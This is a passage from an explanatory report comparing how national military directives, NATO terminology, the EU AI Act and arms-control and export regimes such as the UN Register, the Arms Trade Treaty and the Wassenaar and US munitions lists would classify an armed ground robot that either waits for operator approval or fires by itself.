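China is not known to have published an order comparable to the US directive. Its papers for the CCW describe what it would consider an unacceptable autonomous weapon, but they are diplomatic documents, and nothing public shows that Chinese units apply those criteria when they buy or use robots. A Chinese officer with the patrol robot might have detailed instructions about its switch, but outsiders have not seen any such instructions and so cannot use them to classify the robot.

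South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence or security. That leaves classification to the defence ministry, which has published no definition that would settle the old dispute about whether the SGR-A1 sentry had an automatic firing mode. A company that sold the sentry's person-detecting software to shopping centres could still come under the law for that product.

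Israel's military relies on internal directives that are mostly secret. In 2024, responding to reports about its target-suggestion software, it said its directives require analysts to examine each suggested target independently. That suggests a rule close to semi-automatic control, but the statement was about intelligence work, so it does not establish what the operator of an armed vehicle must do.

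Ukraine has more experience with armed ground robots than any of these states. Its defence ministry authorises individual models, which allows units to buy and use them but is not a public ruling on who selects the targets. Ukrainian officials say that a soldier must control lethal decisions. If that policy has no exceptions, it permits the patrol robot's first switch position and rules out the second, but no published order is known to make the policy binding.

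Britain, South Korea, Israel and Ukraine have also endorsed a US-led 2023 political declaration on military AI. It calls on states to build in safeguards, including the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not classify weapons.

### NATO's terms and the EU's AI law

NATO has agreed on definitions of "automated" and "autonomous", but not of a lethal autonomous weapon. It defines an automated system as one that responds to inputs by following a "predetermined set of rules" and produces a predictable outcome. An autonomous system pursues goals within set limits, using information about a changing situation, and may act in ways nobody predicted.

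NATO's distinction between automated and autonomous concerns how the machine reaches its decision, whereas the US definitions concern whether a person selects the target. A robot that fires at any person-sized shape inside a marked zone would probably be automated in NATO's vocabulary, because it follows a simple rule. Under the US directive, it is an autonomous weapon. If officers from two allied armies describe a robot as "automated, not autonomous", one may mean that its behaviour is predictable and the other that a soldier approves each shot. Agreed terms help allies write common documents, but they are not permission to use a weapon.

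The European Union's AI Act is binding, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The patrol robot is therefore outside the Act in either switch position while an army uses it only for defence. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, a military system used for law enforcement or public security does come under the Act, as its introductory text explains. If a border police force borrowed the robot to watch for smugglers, even with the gun removed, the force and its supplier would have to check which of the Act's duties applied to the detection software.

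### The same robot in seven countries

The table assumes that each army intends to use the robot in armed conflict. "No public label" means that the state is not known to have published a military definition that settles how the robot is classified.

| Country | Switch on "operator approves" | Switch on "fires by itself" | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Semi-autonomous mode of a weapon that also has an autonomous one | Autonomous; also operator-supervised if an operator can intervene in time | Senior approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless waived |
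| United Kingdom | No public label | No public label | Legal review; policy requires context-appropriate human involvement |
| Russia | No public label | No public label | Legal review; the government chooses the form of human control |
| China | No public label | No public label | Legal review; internal requirements unknown |
| South Korea | No public label | No public label | Legal review; general AI law does not apply |
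| Israel | No public label | No public label | Internal directives, mostly unpublished |
| Ukraine | No public label | No public label, but contrary to officials' stated policy | Legal review; ministry authorisation of the model |

Article 36 requires the legal reviews in the table for all of these states except the United States and Israel, which it does not bind. The United States requires the reviews under its own directives.

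| Kind of rule | Example | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | EU AI Act; South Korea's AI law | The legislature, or officials where the statute allows exceptions |
| Binding military order | Directive 3000.09; JSP 936 | The ministry, by rewriting it; for the US senior review, the deputy secretary of defense by waiver |
| Policy | Britain's 2022 statement; Ukrainian officials' statements on human control | Ministers or the government |
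| Diplomatic position | Russia's view that states should choose the form of control | The government, at any time |

In Geneva, Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. Different national rules could also complicate joint operations. If a US unit and a Ukrainian unit guarded the same road with identical robots that had an automatic mode, the American commander would need approval from Washington for the robots, even if nobody planned to use that mode. The Ukrainian commander might have only a general policy to follow. Before sharing robots or operators, the two armies would have to agree in writing on who may switch on the automatic mode, because the terms "autonomous" and "automated" do not specify this.

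## Arms-control and export categories

Arms-control and export lists classify a ground robot mainly by its weight, armour and gun calibre. The criterion in paragraph 25 of the expert group's report is whether the robot can select and attack a target by itself, regardless of those three features. The same robot can therefore receive unrelated classifications under the two approaches.

The five main instruments have different purposes. Governments voluntarily report the arms they buy and sell to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The Arms Trade Treaty obliges its parties to assess the risks of an export before allowing it. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited how many heavy weapons each side could keep. The Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list and the US Munitions List identify goods that need an export licence.

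### The UN Register's wording

The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 to help governments notice destabilising build-ups of arms. It covers seven categories of major weapons, plus small arms and light weapons, and reporting is voluntary.

Under the official definitions in an experts' report published by the United Nations (2016), an armoured combat vehicle is a tracked, semi-tracked or wheeled self-propelled vehicle "with armoured protection and cross-country capability". It must also either be designed and equipped to carry a squad of at least four infantry soldiers, or have a missile launcher or "an integral or organic weapon of at least 12.5 millimetres calibre". "Integral or organic" means, roughly, that the weapon is built into the vehicle or is part of its standard equipment.

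A battle tank must weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and have a high-velocity, direct-fire main gun of at least 75 mm. It also needs high cross-country mobility and a high level of protection.

Both definitions are unchanged in UNODA's *El comercio de armas notificado en el mundo* (2023), a guide for officials who compile national reports. US Commerce Department export rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 742*, use the same thresholds to describe major weapons systems.

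### Applying the thresholds

The 12.5 mm threshold is just low enough to include half-inch (12.7 mm) machine guns, such as the one on the invented patrol robot. The definition sets no minimum level of protection or weight, so the robot's light armour is enough and its low weight doesn't exclude it. The robot's specification doesn't mention cross-country capability, but if it can cross rough ground, it belongs in the same category as a crewed infantry fighting vehicle some 30 times its weight.

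| Vehicle | Weight against 16.5 t | Gun against 12.5 mm | Gun against 75 mm | Register category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot, 12.7 mm gun | 15.6 t short | 0.2 mm over | 62.3 mm short | Armoured combat vehicle, if it has cross-country capability |
| Same robot, 7.62 mm gun | 15.6 t short | 4.88 mm short | 67.38 mm short | None for the vehicle |
| 10-tonne vehicle, 30 mm cannon | 6.5 t short | 17.5 mm over | 45 mm short | Armoured combat vehicle, if it has armour and cross-country capability |

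None of the three is a battle tank, because each falls below the minimum weight and calibre. The patrol robot weighs 0.9 tonnes, less than an eighteenth of the minimum weight. The 2016 experts considered a proposal to remove the weight requirement, but the 10-tonne vehicle still would not have qualified because its cannon is too small.

The weight limit could matter more for a future uncrewed tank. Without an armoured crew compartment, a vehicle might carry a 105 mm gun and weigh only 12 tonnes. The Register would count it as an armoured combat vehicle, even though it had a tank's firepower.

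Small changes to its weapons can also bring a light robot under the definition. The version with a 7.62 mm gun would qualify if its maker added an anti-tank missile launcher. Among real machines, the Uran-9 resembles the 10-tonne example. Platform-M's only gun is a 7.62 mm machine gun, but it might qualify through its grenade launchers, because the definition refers to a "weapon" of at least 12.5 mm rather than a gun.

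Some armed robots fall outside the category. UNIDIR's *Uncrewed Ground Systems* (2023), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes legged machines that can carry adapted small arms. They would not qualify even with a heavier gun, because the definition covers only tracked and wheeled vehicles. A vehicle packed with explosives would not qualify either if it had no gun or missile launcher and could not carry a squad. The Register's missile category includes some remotely piloted vehicles with a range of at least 25 km, but UNODA reads that provision as covering aerial vehicles.

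### Uncrewed aircraft have their own entries

The definition of an armoured combat vehicle does not mention a crew, so it covers both crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The guide confirms this reading by telling states to report other unmanned weapons together with their crewed equivalents. The guide encourages states to indicate when an item is unmanned or remotely piloted, but a report without this information is still valid.

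In 2016 the experts recommended splitting the combat aircraft category into manned aircraft and unmanned combat aerial vehicles. In 2022 another group of experts agreed to add unmanned helicopters and other rotary-wing craft to the attack helicopter category, according to a United Nations (2022) meeting record. In the current headings listed by UNODA, unmanned systems appear only in these two categories.

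The difference affects which machines governments report. An unmanned fixed-wing aircraft belongs in the Register's combat aircraft category if it was designed, equipped or modified to attack targets with guns, bombs or other weapons, and there is no minimum calibre. An aircraft of this kind with a 7.62 mm machine gun would therefore count, while a ground robot with the same gun would not count as an armoured combat vehicle.

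Even the aircraft entries do not separate control modes, so a drone whose pilot approves every shot and one that selects its own targets both go in the unmanned subcategory. The 2016 experts discussed what "automated versions of conventional arms" might mean for the Register, but their recommendations on unmanned weapons covered only aircraft.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty entered into force in December 2014, but the United States and Russia are not parties to it. Article 2 lists the seven categories of the UN Register of Conventional Arms and adds small arms and light weapons. Under Article 5, a party's national definitions of the seven categories must cover at least what the Register's descriptions covered when the treaty entered into force.

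The three vehicles are therefore classified the same way as under the Register, unless a party has chosen broader definitions. The treaty may still cover the 7.62 mm robot's machine gun as a small arm or light weapon, even though the robot itself falls outside the vehicle categories.

Control mode can matter when a party decides whether to authorise an export. The party must first assess whether the buyer could use the weapon to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law, and it must refuse authorisation if an overriding risk remains despite measures to reduce it. If the party knows that the patrol robot's automatic mode cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, it must take that into account, although this does not affect the robot's category.

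### The European forces treaty

NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 1990. It capped five types of heavy weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals, and its parties exchanged figures and allowed inspectors onto their bases. The British Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2017), for example, reports that the number of British armoured combat vehicles within the treaty's scope rose by 11% in a year, while the number of battle tanks fell by 6%.

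The treaty uses the same 16.5-tonne and 75 mm thresholds for tanks as the Register, but its armoured combat vehicle category is harder to apply to a robot. Two of the category's three types, armoured personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles, carry an infantry squad. The third, the heavy armament combat vehicle, weighs at least 6 tonnes and has a gun of at least 75 mm.

None of the three example vehicles fits any of these types. The 10-tonne vehicle is heavy enough for the third, but its 30 mm cannon is too small, and it carries no soldiers. A government could argue that the treaty's general description still covers it, because the drafters wrote that armoured combat vehicles "include" the three types. They were writing in 1990 with crewed vehicles in mind and had no obvious reason to address infantry fighting vehicles that carry no infantry.

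The question has little practical effect now. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023. The United States and other NATO members responded by suspending the treaty's operation, and they are not known to have resumed it.

### The Wassenaar and US lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls. Each participating state has to put the controls in the group's *Munitions List* (2022) into its own law because the list is not a treaty. The members were still reviewing the list in 2025, according to a statement by the group, so an exporter should check the national version in force.

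Entry ML6 covers ground vehicles "specially designed or modified for military use" and their components. It includes armed and armoured military vehicles and sets no minimum calibre. It therefore covers all three example vehicles, including the robot with the 7.62 mm gun that the Register leaves out.

Calibre does affect how the gun itself is classified on the Wassenaar list. Entry ML1 covers automatic weapons of 12.7 mm or less, and ML2 covers larger ones. The patrol robot's machine gun therefore falls under ML1, although it is large enough to make the robot an armoured combat vehicle in the Register.

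The patrol robot belongs under ground vehicles, ML6. An exporter who searches the list for "robot" may wrongly choose the entry for robots designed for military use, because the list defines a robot as a programmable manipulating mechanism, such as a mechanical arm. ML6 does not distinguish crewed vehicles from uncrewed ones, whereas the aircraft entry, ML10, lists unmanned aircraft separately.

Category VII of the US Munitions List, part of the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), covers tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and other armed ground vehicles, so the patrol robot would need a licence with either gun. The category also includes kits that convert a listed vehicle to run without a driver. This is the clearest distinction between crewed and uncrewed ground vehicles in any of the five instruments, but it concerns driving, and the kits are covered whether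 a remote operator or software steers the vehicle.

The August 2025 revision of the US list added a licence exemption for certain activities involving unmanned underwater vehicles. The exemption shows that regulators can write separate rules for uncrewed machines, and that such rules may loosen control as well as tighten it.

### When the parts travel separately

A manufacturer could sell a bare vehicle and the parts that turn it into a weapon in separate shipments. A vehicle that a civilian company designed for farms may not be on a munitions list. Armour that stops rifle bullets can qualify a civilian off-road vehicle for such a list, but the Wassenaar entry applies only to those rated above 4,500 kg, five times the patrol robot's weight.

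The gun mount is easier to control under export rules. Ireland's 2026 military export list, published in the Irish Statute Book, includes gun-mountings, which it defines as fixtures designed to mount a gun on a ground vehicle, aircraft, vessel or structure. The Council of the European Union uses the same definition. An exporter may therefore need a licence for the mount even if the vehicle does not need one. Fitting a special weapon mounting can also count as modifying the vehicle for military use, which brings the vehicle under ML6.

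Entry ML21 covers software specially designed or modified to operate listed equipment, and software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment. The second part matters most for robots, because software that lets a farm vehicle find people and aim a gun at them could need a licence even though the vehicle did not. ML5 covers fire-control and target-tracking equipment. Under these entries, the need for a licence does not depend on whether an operator approves the shot.

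The Register has no equivalent controls on parts. UNODA tells states to report a complete weapon shipped as a disassembled kit, but not to report components.

| Item shipped | UN Register | Wassenaar-based export list |
|---|---|---|
| Bare civilian vehicle weighing 900 kg | Not reported | Usually outside the munitions list |
| 12.7 mm machine gun | Light weapon, if portable | Controlled under ML1 |
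| Mount for that gun | Not reported | Controlled under ML1 |
| Software designed to aim and fire the gun | Not reported | Controlled under ML21 |
| Complete armed robot in crates | Reported as a complete vehicle, if it meets the definition | Controlled under ML6 |

An army could buy the first four items from different suppliers and assemble the same robot as an army that buys the fifth, yet no country would have reported an armoured combat vehicle. States are also invited to declare weapons they acquire from domestic production, but the Register puts less emphasis on these than on imports and exports. It is therefore a poor record of the robots that countries such as Ukraine build for themselves.

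### Should reports include autonomy?

The best argument for adding control mode to the Register is that control mode affects how much force a buyer can use. Suppose an army imports 100 remotely controlled robots and has 20 trained operators, each able to control one robot at a time. It can fight with only 20 robots at once. If the robots can also select targets and fire by themselves, the army might be able to use all 100. The Register would list 100 robots in both cases, but a neighbour worried about a sudden attack would want to know which kind the army had.

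Sellers could report this without a new category by using the standard form's remarks column to state that a robot has no crew and whether it comes with an automatic firing mode. A separate subcategory for armed uncrewed ground vehicles, modelled on the one for aircraft, would go further by removing the calibre threshold that excludes the 7.62 mm robot. UNIDIR notes that machines able to move between land, sea and air may not fit categories based on where they operate and might be better sorted by capability.

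The main objection is that nobody can readily verify software from outside. An inspector can measure a gun barrel and weigh a vehicle, but two robots that look identical may have different firing modes. A demonstration could prove that a robot has an automatic mode, but an inspector who watches it wait for an operator's approval cannot rule one out, because the mode might be locked or hidden.

This objection is much stronger against a binding limit than against voluntary reporting. Under a treaty that capped the number of robots able to fire by themselves, a state could gain an advantage by hiding that ability, and inspectors who only counted vehicles would miss it. The Register already relies on what governments choose to declare. Its main check is that the exporter and the importer may both report a sale, and both should know which firing modes the contract included. Their reports could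 still be wrong, but other governments could ask about any disagreement between them.

Political resistance may be harder to overcome. According to a UN transcript, one delegation in the General Assembly's 2025 disarmament debate said it was sceptical of attempts to expand the Register. It objected that states had used the Register for purposes outside its scope, such as setting the terms of arms embargoes. The 2016 experts had also worried about falling participation, and a longer form might discourage more governments from reporting.

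Software updates would remain a problem even if states agreed to report control modes. The Register records a weapon for the year it changes hands. If an update added an automatic mode two years later, the original entry would be out of date, but the update would not count as a new vehicle transfer. States would need to report such updates separately, or declare each year which modes the robots they already owned could use.
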